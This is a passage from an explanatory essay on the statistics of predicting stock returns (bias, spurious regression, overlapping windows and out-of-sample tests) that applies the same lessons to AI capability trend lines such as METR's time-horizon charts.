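Jonathan Lewellen (2004) replied that the usual correction can be too large. Suppose a sample of 600 months gives an estimated persistence of 0.997. Kendall's formula implies that such estimates are too low by almost 0.007 on average. But if the true persistence cannot exceed 1, this estimate is too low by at most 0.003, which also limits the bias in the slope. Using this limit, Lewellen found stronger evidence that dividend yields predict returns. The assumption is reasonable for a dividend yield because, if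 persistence were above 1, prices would drift away from dividends at an accelerating rate.

### Spurious regression and the search for predictors

Two unrelated series can appear connected because both are persistent. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of independent random walks and regressed one on the other. The t-statistic fell beyond ±1.96 in 76% of the regressions, when it should have done so in about 5%. Each series wanders from its starting point and stays away for long periods, so over a limited stretch the two often seem to move together or in opposite directions.

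More data do not help, because as Phillips later proved, the t-statistic in such a regression grows without limit as the sample gets longer, which eventually makes a false finding almost certain. Training compute and AI benchmark indices both rise steadily, so a close fit between their levels is weak evidence that either would predict the other if one of the trends changed.

*Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?* (Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin, 2002) showed that this problem can affect stock returns, even though they are far less persistent than random walks. A return is the sum of an expected return, which nobody observes, and a large amount of noise. If the expected return moves slowly, an unrelated slow indicator can match its movements by chance, while the noise hides the persistence that researchers would normally treat as a warning sign.

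Ferson and colleagues simulated this situation with 824 months of data. The expected return accounted for 10% of the variance of returns, and both it and the unrelated indicator had a persistence of 0.98. A researcher would have needed a t-statistic of 3.6, instead of the usual 1.96, to keep the false positive rate at 5%, even after applying a standard correction for persistence in the errors. When the simulations matched the samples of well-known earlier studies, 7 of 17 results that had looked significant no longer did.

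In the simulations, the spurious relationship appears only when expected returns themselves change slowly. If expected returns were constant, even a very persistent indicator would cause no spurious regression, although the Stambaugh bias could remain. The finding therefore casts doubt on whether a particular indicator tracks expected returns. It casts much less doubt on whether expected returns vary, and it does not show that returns are unpredictable.

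The problem gets worse when researchers try many indicators and publish the best. To simulate this, Ferson and colleagues drew 500 monthly economic series at random and had an analyst choose the one with the highest R². In a sample of 66 months, an analyst who had searched 250 series needed a t-statistic of 5.2 to account for the search alone. When expected returns were also persistent and accounted for 15% of the variance, the required t-statistic rose to 6.3. The search tends to select persistent series because they most often produce large t-statistics by chance.

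When expected returns were persistent, choosing the best of only 5 to 10 indicators raised the required t-statistic as much as choosing the best of 50 to 100 did when returns were not persistent. If economists had collectively tried only ten indicators, all the individual regressions in the earlier studies could have been spurious.

The published indicators do look like the product of such a search. Their median persistence was 0.95, against 0.02 for the 500 random series. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because Ferson and colleagues had replaced 361 of the 500 series with their monthly changes, which are usually much less persistent than levels. They did this because the levels looked like random walks. There are also economic reasons to expect a good predictor to be persistent, since expected returns may depend on slow-moving things such as growth rates and real interest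 rates.

### Correcting the standard errors

Economists knew about overlap long before these papers, and most studies tried to correct for it. The correct standard error depends on how the errors from different windows are related. In 1980 Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick proposed estimating these relationships from the data for every pair of overlapping windows and adding them up. In small samples the total can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Whitney Newey and Kenneth West fixed this in 1987 by giving less weight to pairs of windows that start further apart. Their method became standard in finance.

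The method works well when the overlap is short compared with the sample, but not with five-year returns in 50 years of data. Its smaller weights leave out part of the dependence that a slow indicator creates. It must also estimate dozens of relationships from about ten independent periods, and these estimates are too low for the same reason that estimates of persistence are.

Boudoukh and colleagues (2019) tested the method on simulated 600-month samples with no predictability and an indicator as persistent as Shiller's ratio. The average Newey–West standard error was 72% of the true value for one-year returns and 55% for five-year returns. A t-statistic below −1.96 should occur 2.5% of the time by chance, but at five years it occurred 12.1% of the time. Keeping false findings at 2.5% would have required a cutoff of about −4. The Hansen–Hodrick standard errors also varied widely from sample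 to sample.

Adding more lags to account for dependence between more distant errors can make the problem worse. In 66-month samples, when Ferson and colleagues allowed 36 lags instead of 12 in their version of the method, the t-statistic needed for significance rose from 2.9 to 4.8. The extra terms made the standard error noisier, so it was more often much too small.

Hodrick (1992) instead assumed that returns are unpredictable, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of overlap rather than estimate it. One can also reverse the regression, using the sum of the indicator's last 60 monthly values to predict a one-month return. The pairings of returns and earlier indicator values stay the same, and the outcomes no longer overlap. But a 60-month sum is even more persistent than the indicator itself. Boudoukh and colleagues (2020) found that, on a comparable scale, the reversed regression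 had a bias 25% larger than the ordinary overlapping regression when monthly persistence was 0.99, and about twice as large when it was 0.90.

Rossen Valkanov noted in 2003 that a five-year horizon is a substantial fraction of most samples. Standard theory assumes that this fraction shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Valkanov held it fixed and found that the t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size instead of converging to a fixed distribution. He therefore divided the t-statistic by that square root and compared the result with simulated critical values.

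Erik Hjalmarsson suggested a simpler rule in *New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions*, which is to divide the ordinary t-statistic by the square root of the horizon. At a horizon of 60 months, an apparently overwhelming t-statistic of 10 becomes 1.3. This corrects only for overlap, so an indicator such as the dividend yield still needs a correction for the Stambaugh bias. The rule is also slightly too strict, because it assumes the indicator does not change within a window.

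The strength of the evidence for Shiller's ratio depends considerably on the correction used. With data since 1883, Newey–West t-statistics for the longer horizons lie between 3.5 and 4.9, which most readers would take as proof. When Boudoukh and colleagues (2019) calculated the standard errors assuming no predictability, the t-statistics fell to about 2. In simulations that also allowed for the Stambaugh bias, a useless indicator produced a slope at least as large about 10% of the time, so more than 130 years of data provide suggestive evidence rather than proof.

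Researchers can also forecast long-horizon returns without measuring them directly, by estimating the one-month slope and the persistence ρ, then multiplying the slope by (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ). This uses all 600 months properly and gives a more precise answer. But it assumes that the predictive regression's simple equation for the indicator holds at every horizon, and if it doesn't, the answer will be wrong no matter how much data there is. Combining results from several countries or assets also adds information, to the extent that their returns don't move together.

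### What long horizons can still show

An indicator with a weak t-statistic may still be useful, because a test with only about ten independent periods would often miss a real relationship. In simulations of five-year returns over 50 years, Boudoukh and colleagues (2019) found that 90% of the estimated slopes lay between −0.43 and 0.45 when the true slope was zero. When they set the true slope equal to the one estimated from actual data, the range was −0.27 to 0.61. Most estimates would be unsurprising in either case, so they give people little reason to change their minds about whether returns are predictable.

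Some economists defend long horizons because they can make certain relationships easier to detect. John Campbell argued this in *Why Long Horizons*, which studies tests on returns with a slow-moving predictable part. That part is tiny compared with the noise in a single month, but it accumulates over several years. Campbell found that some long-horizon tests still have more power (the chance of detecting a real relationship) than short-horizon tests after correcting for their tendency to raise false alarms.

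If an indicator predicts nothing, its estimated slope should still grow with the horizon in a specific way, so a departure from that pattern is evidence that it predicts something. Suppose the one-year and two-year slopes are both 0.10. With the persistence and standard errors of the dividend yield in the 2005 draft, neither is significant (their t-statistics are about 1.5 and 0.8). But if the yield predicted nothing, a one-year slope of 0.10 should come with a two-year slope of about 0.195, give or take 0.02. A two-year slope of 0.10 would be more than four standard errors too low.

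Boudoukh and colleagues built a joint test on this idea and applied it to ten indicators. Dividend yields failed because their slopes grew much as chance would predict. The share of new equity in all new securities that companies issue passed easily, as did the net payout yield, which adds share repurchases to dividends and subtracts new share issues. The net payout yield's R² was 23% at one year, 38% at two years and 26% at five, a pattern that sampling error rarely produces. However, two of the draft's three authors had helped propose this measure, and the test does not adjust for how many indicators economists had tried before finding ones that worked.

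The joint test doesn't help in the most common case, where an indicator has a small real effect on next month's return and that effect fades gradually, because the slopes then follow the same pattern as they would by chance. The test can detect an indicator whose effect arrives late or fades at an unusual rate.

Economic theory can add evidence that returns alone do not contain. John Cochrane pointed out in 2008 that when share prices are high relative to dividends, either dividends must later grow quickly or returns must be low, unless the price-dividend ratio keeps rising forever. If the ratio does not predict dividend growth, it must predict returns. Checking whether it predicts dividend growth is therefore a much more powerful test than regressing returns on the ratio. But Boudoukh and colleagues (2019) cite newer studies that find dividend growth is predictable, which weakens the argument.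 All these tests also use the data in which economists discovered their indicators, so none can replace a forecast of returns that nobody had yet seen.

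## What happened when predictors of stock returns met new data?

A more demanding test of a predictor is to forecast each year's return using only the information available at the time.

### Forecasting with only past data

Suppose an investor at the end of 1965 wants to forecast next year's equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. Using data up to 1965, the investor fits a regression that predicts the premium from the dividend yield, then enters the current yield to get a forecast for 1966. A year later, the investor adds the new observation, refits the regression and forecasts 1967, and so on until the data run out.

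The usual benchmark is the average equity premium up to the date of the forecast, which is what someone who thought the premium unpredictable would use. The out-of-sample R² compares the squared errors of the two forecasts:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(r(t) − r̂(t))² / Σ(r(t) − r̄(t))²

Here r(t) is the actual premium, r̂(t) is the forecast based on the indicator, and r̄(t) is the historical average. Both forecasts use only data from before t. The result is positive if the indicator's forecasts were more accurate than the historical average. Unlike an ordinary R², it can fall far below zero.

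For example, suppose the premium over three years is +20%, −10% and +15%. The historical average forecast is about 6% each year, so its errors are 14, −16 and 9 points, and their squares add up to 533. An indicator shows that shares are expensive and gives forecasts of 3%, 4% and 5%. Its errors are 17, −14 and 10, and their squares add up to 585. The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 585/533, or about −10%. The low forecasts reduced the squared error in the year shares fell, but increased it by more in the two good years.

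### Seventeen indicators up to 2005

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, ran this test on 17 indicators that earlier researchers had recommended, including valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation, stock volatility and measures of how many new shares companies were issuing. Some series went back to 1872, and all ended by 2005. They began forecasting 20 years after the start of each series, and also tried starting in 1965. To judge significance, they simulated 10,000 histories in which an indicator was as persistent as the real one but predicted nothing, so their tests allow for the Stambaugh bias.

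Twelve of the 17 indicators had no significant relationship with the annual premium even in-sample. The table shows some of the best known of the 17. The third column of figures shows how well the line fitted to all years did in the last 30. All figures include a small adjustment for the number of fitted coefficients.

| Indicator | In-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², all years | In-sample R², 1976–2005 | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
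|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5% | −2.1% | −4.8% | −15.1% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1% | −1.8% | −2.1% | −6.0% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2% | −1.7% | −12.4% | −29.3% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | 6.6% | −1.8% | −8.1% | −18.0% |
| Equity share of new issues | 9.2% | 2.0% | −10.4% | −15.3% |
| Consumption-wealth ratio, with hindsight | 15.7% | 16.8% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Consumption-wealth ratio, without hindsight | – | −4.3% | – | −12.4% |

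The last two rows show how easily hindsight can enter a test that looks out-of-sample. The consumption-wealth ratio compares household spending with wealth and income, using estimated weights. The economists who proposed it refitted the predictive regression at each date but estimated the weights from the full sample. When Welch and Goyal estimated the weights using only past data, the out-of-sample R² fell from 16.8% to −4.3%.

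Combining indicators made the forecasts worse. A regression on all of them had an in-sample R² of 13.8% and an out-of-sample R² of −139%. Welch and Goyal also tried a rule that switched every year to whichever combination had forecast best so far, and its out-of-sample R² was −22.5%.

Many of the apparent successes came from the oil crisis, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then recovered to 95 by June 1975. This episode produced more than half of the dividend-price ratio's out-of-sample gains in its best period, from 1937 to 1984. The equity share of new issues was the only indicator to pass the annual test without hindsight, but its success also depended on the oil crisis. When forecasts began in 1965, its out-of-sample R² was −1.0%.

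In a first version of the paper, Goyal and Welch (2004) concluded that none of the variables they tested would have helped a real investor, and that the equity premium had not been predictable for practical purposes. In the more cautious published version, they call most of the models unstable or even spurious and recommend "a healthy skepticism".

### Can a real predictor fail the test?

Several economists replied that a bad out-of-sample score is weak evidence against an indicator. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian had shown in 2004 that in-sample tests are more likely to detect a real predictive relationship. An in-sample test fits one line to all the data, whereas the early forecasts in an out-of-sample test come from lines fitted to only a few decades.

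Cochrane (2008), in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, considered the most favourable case possible for dividend yields as an indicator, in which returns are predictable and yields vary only because expected returns vary. He found that the out-of-sample R² is poor even in this case.

Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, derived a simple formula that explains why. Let β be the true slope, V the variance of the indicator and σ² the variance of the unpredictable part of returns. After t months of data, the expected squared errors are approximately

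historical average: σ² + β²V + σ²/t

predictive regression: σ² + 2σ²/t

The historical average misses the predictable part of returns, β²V, but estimating it adds only one small error, σ²/t. The regression captures the predictable part but has two numbers to estimate, so it adds twice as much error. Subtracting one line from the other and dividing by σ² gives

expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − 1/t

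With 20 years of monthly data, a predictor should be expected to beat the historical average only if its true monthly R² is above 1/t, where t is the number of months, or 0.42%. Guo and Wachter estimate that the true monthly R² of published predictors averages about 0.14%. A real predictor of that strength would need more than 700 months of data, or about 60 years, to meet this standard.

They also tested whether the predictors at least got the direction of returns right. For each of 46 published predictors, they simulated an investor who held more shares than usual when the predictor was favourable and fewer when it was unfavourable. The investor used past data to judge which was which, but never forecast the size of the return. This strategy makes money when the forecast is 3% and the return is 1%, whereas a squared-error test would rate that forecast worse than a forecast of zero.

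The strategies earned an average of 0.16% a month beyond what their exposure to the market explained, with a t-statistic of 4.6. This is fairly strong evidence that the indicators as a group contained some information. However, Guo and Wachter scaled each strategy to a volatility of about 5% a month, so the average gain was only about a thirtieth of a strategy's usual monthly fluctuation.

Welch and Goyal had already answered the point about power. They accept that anyone certain the relationship is stable should rely on in-sample tests, but few people can be certain, and an out-of-sample test is one way to check. They also argue that only indicators with significant in-sample results need checking, and that the out-of-sample test has reasonable power for those. In simulations of a stable relationship based on the book-to-market ratio, the out-of-sample test was significant 42% of the time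 overall, but 67% of the time when the in-sample result was significant.

They also point out that most of the models did well early and badly late. If the only problem were too little data for estimating the slope, the forecasts would have been poor at first and improved as data accumulated.

Estimation error explains only a small part of the dividend-price ratio's failure to predict stock returns in the 30 years after 1976. By 1976 a forecaster had more than 100 years of annual data, so the penalty for estimation error, roughly 1/t with t years of data, was below one percentage point on average. The actual score for the next 30 years was −15.1%. Even the line fitted with hindsight did worse than a simple average in those years, so the rest of the failure must be due to bad luck or a change in the relationship between the ratio and returns.

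Bad luck is hard to rule out as an explanation for these predictors' failures on new data. In a 2005 draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed that even a real predictor whose relationship to returns stays constant is quite likely to do badly for a long time. Thirty years of slow-moving valuations contain only a few independent episodes. Out-of-sample failure is therefore good evidence that investors could not have relied on these forecasts at the time, but much weaker evidence that the indicators and returns are unrelated.

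### Sensible restrictions and very small R²s

The published version of that draft, Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008), argued that no sensible investor would follow a regression blindly. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to share prices. In theory, this should mean high returns, but the slope estimated from the data available at the time was negative, so the regression forecast a negative premium.

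Campbell and Thompson set the slope to zero when its sign contradicted theory, and set the forecast premium to zero when it was negative. These two restrictions almost always improved the out-of-sample results and never made them worse. With both in place, all four valuation ratios had an out-of-sample R² of at least 2% for annual returns.

Campbell and Thompson also took the slope from theory. In a simple model of steady growth, the expected return on shares equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends, so a one-point rise in the yield should raise the forecast by one point. Monthly out-of-sample R²s for the valuation ratios ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% when they estimated the line freely, and from 0.24% to 0.97% when they took it from theory. They claim only that a slightly wrong fixed slope can do less harm than one estimated from noisy returns, not that the model is accurate.

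Guo and Wachter's later results also suggest that the benefit comes mainly from reducing noise. Ruling out negative forecasts improved accuracy, but a matching upper limit on forecasts improved it nearly as much, even though economic theory gives no reason for such a limit.

An R² below 1% sounds useless, but Campbell and Thompson showed that it can be valuable to an investor. The right comparison is with the square of the Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average premium divided by its standard deviation. For an investor who trades off average return against variance, using the forecast raises the average excess return by a proportion of

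R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)/S²

which is close to R²/S² when both numbers are small. For US shares since 1871, the monthly S² is about 1.2%. The ten-year earnings-price ratio had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%, and 0.43/1.2 is 36%. For a moderately cautious investor, this would have added about 1.7 percentage points a year, though partly by taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson add that a large R² would be suspicious, since anyone who had found one could quickly become rich.

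Welch and Goyal were not persuaded. Of 11 indicators with significant in-sample results for monthly returns, seven still had a negative out-of-sample R² after the restrictions. For the dividend yield, the rule against negative forecasts set the forecast to zero in 54% of months. Some of the gains also came from holding a lot of shares in a century when shares did well, which requires no forecasting skill.

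Any gains also depend on using the same small advantage over hundreds of months. An R² of 0.43% helps very little if someone has to act before one particular event.

### Testing 46 indicators

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study, along with the original 17, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. A few still performed reasonably well on both tests.

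When the researchers used the original data, they reproduced the published results of all but two of the papers, so the original claims were not mistakes in arithmetic. This count comes from UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, which describes a 2021 draft with data up to 2020. The new test was lenient, because most of its data came from the period in which the papers' authors had discovered their variables.

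UCLA Anderson Review names the five variables that did best in the draft, and the final list may differ slightly. The results below come from a table in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov. The table's data also end in 2020. The t-statistics are shown without their signs, and both figures appear where the table reports two versions of an annual test.

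| Variable | Forecast period | In-sample t-statistic | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in consumer spending in the last quarter of the year | Year | 1.8 and 3.4 | 6.9% and 4.9% |
| Accruals (company profits not yet received in cash) | Year | 3.0 and 2.7 | 16.7% and 12.5% |
| Banks' credit standards | Quarter | 1.65 | 2.6% |
| Business investment relative to existing capital | Quarter | 3.4 | 2.3% |
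| Treasury bill rate | Month | 1.7 | 0.1% |

None of these is a valuation ratio. The slope of the earnings-price ratio fell from 0.97 in the first half of its sample to 0.04 in the second, and the slope of the book-to-market ratio fell from 1.02 to −0.02.

Guo and Wachter count 5 of the 46 predictors with a t-statistic above 2 in the extended data. If the predictors were independent and useless, about two or three would pass by luck. The researchers also tested simple trading strategies based on the forecasts, and none of the five best variables significantly outperformed buying and holding shares. Guo and Wachter consider this comparison too harsh, because a strategy that is out of the market part of the time takes less risk.

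A predictor's result in one out-of-sample test was a poor guide to its result in the next. The equity share of new issues was the only annual predictor that succeeded without hindsight in the data up to 2005, but its out-of-sample R² was negative in both annual versions up to 2020. The investment-to-capital ratio failed the earlier annual test badly, with an out-of-sample R² of −18% over the last 30 years of data, but was one of the five best predictors in the later test. It forecast poorly from 1975 to 1998 and better after that.

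Researchers disagree about why so many predictors weakened. The original findings may have been flukes from a long search, or the economy may have changed. Investors may also have learned about the patterns and traded them away. Guo and Wachter favour this last explanation because the gains from their strategies were similar before and during each original sample period but became statistically insignificant after publication. UCLA Anderson Review likewise notes that the surviving variables come from the papers with the fewest citations.

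Trading is peculiar to markets, but a long search or a changing relationship could produce unreliable AI indicators too.

*How to Dominate the Historical Average* (2024) tries to make the forecasts safer with a method that is about as stable as the historical average and uses each indicator only cautiously. It reports that many predictors can then improve on the average. Like Campbell and Thompson's restrictions, the method reduces the damage from a badly estimated slope, which is a different problem from a relationship that has changed.

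### When an indicator's normal level moves

Martin Lettau and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh proposed in 2008 that the relationship between valuations and returns had been fairly stable, but the normal level of valuations had shifted. The dividend yield forecasts returns by its distance from its normal level. If a forecaster keeps using the old level after it has changed, the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction year after year.

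Suppose the normal dividend yield falls from 4% to 2%, perhaps because companies have begun to buy back shares instead of paying dividends. The logarithm of the yield drops by 0.69, so with a slope of 0.1 the forecast return falls by about seven percentage points a year, and an average premium of 6% becomes a forecast of −1%. Yet shares are no more expensive than usual by the new standard. Something like this may have happened in the 1990s. In Welch and Goyal's monthly data, the dividend-price ratio forecast a negative premium from January 1992 onwards, while the market kept rising for another eight years.

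Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found evidence of one shift in the ratio's average around 1991, or of two around 1954 and 1994. When they measured the ratio's distance from its average within each period, that distance predicted returns strongly in-sample, and the slope was much more stable. Combining the periods makes the slope look flatter and the ratio look more persistent than they are within each period.

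Real-time forecasts still did badly, because a forecaster has to recognise the shift and estimate the new normal level. Estimating the level proved harder. Even a forecaster who knew the date of the shift would have had trouble estimating its size, because the average of a slow-moving series is hard to estimate from a short period. With a monthly persistence of 0.98, ten years of data give only about as much information about the average as two independent observations.

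This explanation accounts for both the good fit in hindsight and the bad forecasts at the time. One weakness is that allowing the average to shift at dates chosen afterwards makes almost any series fit better.

### Trying to time the market

In the late 1990s, valuation ratios implied that stock returns would be low, and eventually they were. But even John Campbell and Robert Shiller, who had helped establish these ratios as predictors, did not believe their own regression's most extreme forecasts. They wrote in 2001 that when an indicator has moved so far outside its historical range, "we cannot trust a linear regression line".

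The investment-to-capital ratio gave one of the best warnings of the period. Welch and Goyal used it to forecast the equity premium over the following five years. In log returns, its year-end forecasts fell from 22% in 1995 to 9% in 1996, −1% in 1997 and −9% in 1998, while forecasts from the historical average stayed at 30% or more. The actual premium for 1998 to 2002 was −23%, so the forecast of poor returns was correct, but a five-year forecast can't be used to tell which year prices will fall. Welch and Goyal were reluctant to rely on the result because the forecasts overlap and describe a single crash.

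Clifford Asness, Antti Ilmanen and Thomas Maloney examined in 2017 what investors would have earned by buying shares when they were cheap and selling when they were expensive. In Boudoukh and colleagues' summary, a chart of valuations against ten-year returns looked attractive, but trading on it brought disappointing gains. Over the previous half-century, such strategies did not beat simply holding shares. One reason is that valuations drifted upwards, so shares often looked expensive by past standards. The strategies therefore held too few shares and missed part of the average equity premium.

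Sharp price rises are a more direct warning sign than high valuations. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied US industries from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 cases in which an industry's share prices had at least doubled in two years, in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of those cases, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years, which the researchers counted as a crash.

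Larger rises were much more likely to be followed by a crash. The probability of a crash was about 20% after an industry had outperformed the market by 50% over two years, 53% after 100%, and 80% after 150%. Yet average returns after a sharp rise were not unusually low, because industries that did not crash often kept rising.

In the cases that ended in a crash, prices also rose by about another 30% on average between the signal and the peak. Greenwood and colleagues found that other features, such as rising volatility and a surge in new share issues, helped separate the crashes from the other cases, but these did not show when a crash would begin. Waiting for a larger price rise makes the warning more reliable but leaves less time to act on it.

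## How much independent evidence is in an AI trend line?

An economist testing a predictor of stock returns gets a new return every month. AI forecasters get new data less often, and much of it is closely related to earlier data. METR's time-horizon chart covered 26 models by May 2026. These models came from a handful of developers and were tested on largely the same tasks, and the frontier line follows only those that set a record. Counting them as 26 separate pieces of evidence about the pace of progress leads to overconfidence, much as counting overlapping five-year stock returns as separate observations does.

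### Record-setting models

As Poleg explains in *The Task Horizon*, the frontier line is a running maximum. At each date it shows the longest time horizon that any model had reached so far. A running maximum cannot fall, so it would rise even if AI had stopped improving and models differed only by luck. The first model always sets a record, the second has one chance in two of beating it, the third has one chance in three of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records among n equally good models is therefore

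1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

METR's original data covered 33 models, and 17 of them were the best so far when they came out. If the scores had come in random order, we would expect about 4.1. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference, even though METR concentrates on leading models and skips some releases.

However, using record readings makes the trend line too high. Suppose two models have the same true time horizon and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The higher of the two readings will be about 22% too high on average. If every point had the same upward bias, the slope would be unaffected. But the newest models have the least certain measurements, so the bias is probably largest at the recent end, which makes the line slightly too steep.

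### Related models and shared tasks

Developers often produce several versions of one base model, and these share many of its strengths and weaknesses. On METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, for example, two unnamed models have the same dates as public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) takes them to be other checkpoints (saved versions) of the same pretrained models. Each unnamed model's score differs from its public counterpart's by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. Data points like these add little information about the trend.

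A standard formula shows how much such groups reduce the evidence. If n models come in groups of m, and deviations from the trend have a correlation of c within each group, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

If 12 models come from four base models, three from each, and models with the same base have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 12/2.6, or about 4.6. Even that is too high, because different base models also share training methods and data. The loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed are an extreme case, since one developer trained all 13 models and tested them on one sample of its own code.

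Shared tasks create a different kind of dependence. In its March 2026 note, METR called the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, often worth a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects noise in results that depend on so few tasks.

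On a logarithmic scale, one can write a model's measured time horizon as

measured horizon = true horizon + s + e

where s is an error that comes from the choice of tasks and is the same for every model, and e is specific to one model. Testing more models averages out e but leaves s untouched. The slope depends on differences between models, so s cancels. METR calculates each model's interval separately, as if each had faced its own random draw of tasks. A reader who combines those intervals will therefore tend to overestimate how much testing more models improves the level, and may underestimate how well the data determine the slope.

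The cancellation is only partial, because weak and strong models depend on different tasks. GPT-4's time horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks of a few hours. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the roughly 29 months between the two releases, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one, so the choice of tasks changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

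The revised trend is weaker confirmation of the old one than it appears. The new doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR had kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, some with changes, and these made up about two-thirds of the new suite. METR pointed out that its intervals show how far the estimate might move with entirely new tasks. A suite with this much overlap should have given a result closer to the old estimate.

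### Four years of data contain four yearly growth rates

Suppose a capability index has 49 monthly values spanning four years. Calculating 12-month growth every month gives 37 growth rates. Neighbouring rates share 11 of their 12 months, so the correlation between them is about 0.92 if monthly changes are independent. At most four of the rates can cover completely separate periods.

Treating all 37 rates as independent makes the standard error of average growth about three times too small. Their average is about as precise as an average of 3.5 independent observations. This is slightly less precise than the average of the four separate rates, because the months at the beginning and end of the series are included in fewer windows.

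The average of the four separate rates is just the total change divided by four:

(x(4) − x(0)) / 4

If an index follows a random walk with a trend, the estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel. A longer history therefore improves the estimate, but measuring more often over the same period does not. More frequent measurement would help if the index moved around a fixed trend line and soon returned to it after each deviation. AI indices probably do some of both, since a lucky test result affects only one model, while a better training method stays in use for later models.

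Estimates for separate years show more clearly how little data there is. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, or 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year. Someone who recalculated the trailing 12-month rate at every release in between would have seen it rise several times in a row. Those rises would all have reflected the same difference between two years, so they would not have been separate confirmations of a speedup.

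### Why compute and benchmark scores correlate

Training compute and benchmark scores have both risen steadily, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings, and time horizons grow by 2.8 doublings a year, with each deviating from its trend by about one doubling, independently of the other. Over four years, the correlation between their logarithms would be about 0.89, so compute would seem to explain 79% of the variation in time horizons. Any other quantity that grew as steadily over those years would seem to explain just as much.

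This is the spurious regression problem again, except that AI researchers have strong independent reasons to think compute matters, because they can train models with different amounts of it and measure the result. The correlation over time adds little to that evidence, and researchers can't use it to separate the improvement that came from compute from the improvement that came from better methods introduced in the same years.

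Comparisons within a model family are more informative. If a developer trains a small and a large model at the same time, on the same data and with the same methods, the release date cannot explain the difference in their scores. Mixing families can also distort a trend over time. When dprkay redrew the AECI chart using Anthropic's largest family at each date (first Opus, then Mythos), a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. Fitting the same points without the jump would require a steeper slope.

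Researchers can also compare models that different developers released at about the same time. This removes the common upward trend, but companies with the most compute may also have the best researchers and data, so the comparison can still overstate the effect of compute.

Researchers can also compare changes instead of levels, by checking whether scores rose unusually fast after compute grew unusually fast. In the example above, the correlation between changes would be zero on average, as it should be. But short series contain few changes, and errors in estimating compute make up a larger share of each change than of each level. Comparing changes can still reveal patterns that are hard to see in levels, such as the years when OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their pretraining loss hardly moved.

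### METR's November 2026 update

Testing models on new tasks is the most direct way to get new evidence. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated results, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days), near the fast end of the January interval of 107 to 161 days. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

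The results on METR's harder tasks give some support for the earlier slope, since they could have shown that progress was levelling off. A completely separate test would give stronger support, because METR added these tasks to an existing suite and developers continued to build on earlier models.

Few people have time to attempt very long tasks, so METR often estimates how long they would take. In March, METR compared earlier estimates with the times people actually needed and found that about 80% were within a factor of four. These errors bias the results as well as adding noise. A task is more likely to rank among the longest in the suite if someone has overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. METR's rough correction lowers the time horizons of leading models by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30%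 reduction is about half a doubling, while the trend line rises by nearly eight doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

Tasks that require judgement have no comparable trend line. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verbal ratings show improvement, but they aren't enough to calculate a reliable doubling time. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

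### Two re-analyses of METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to check one of its main assumptions. If a model attempts a task that takes people time t, and p is its chance of success, then METR's method says that

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

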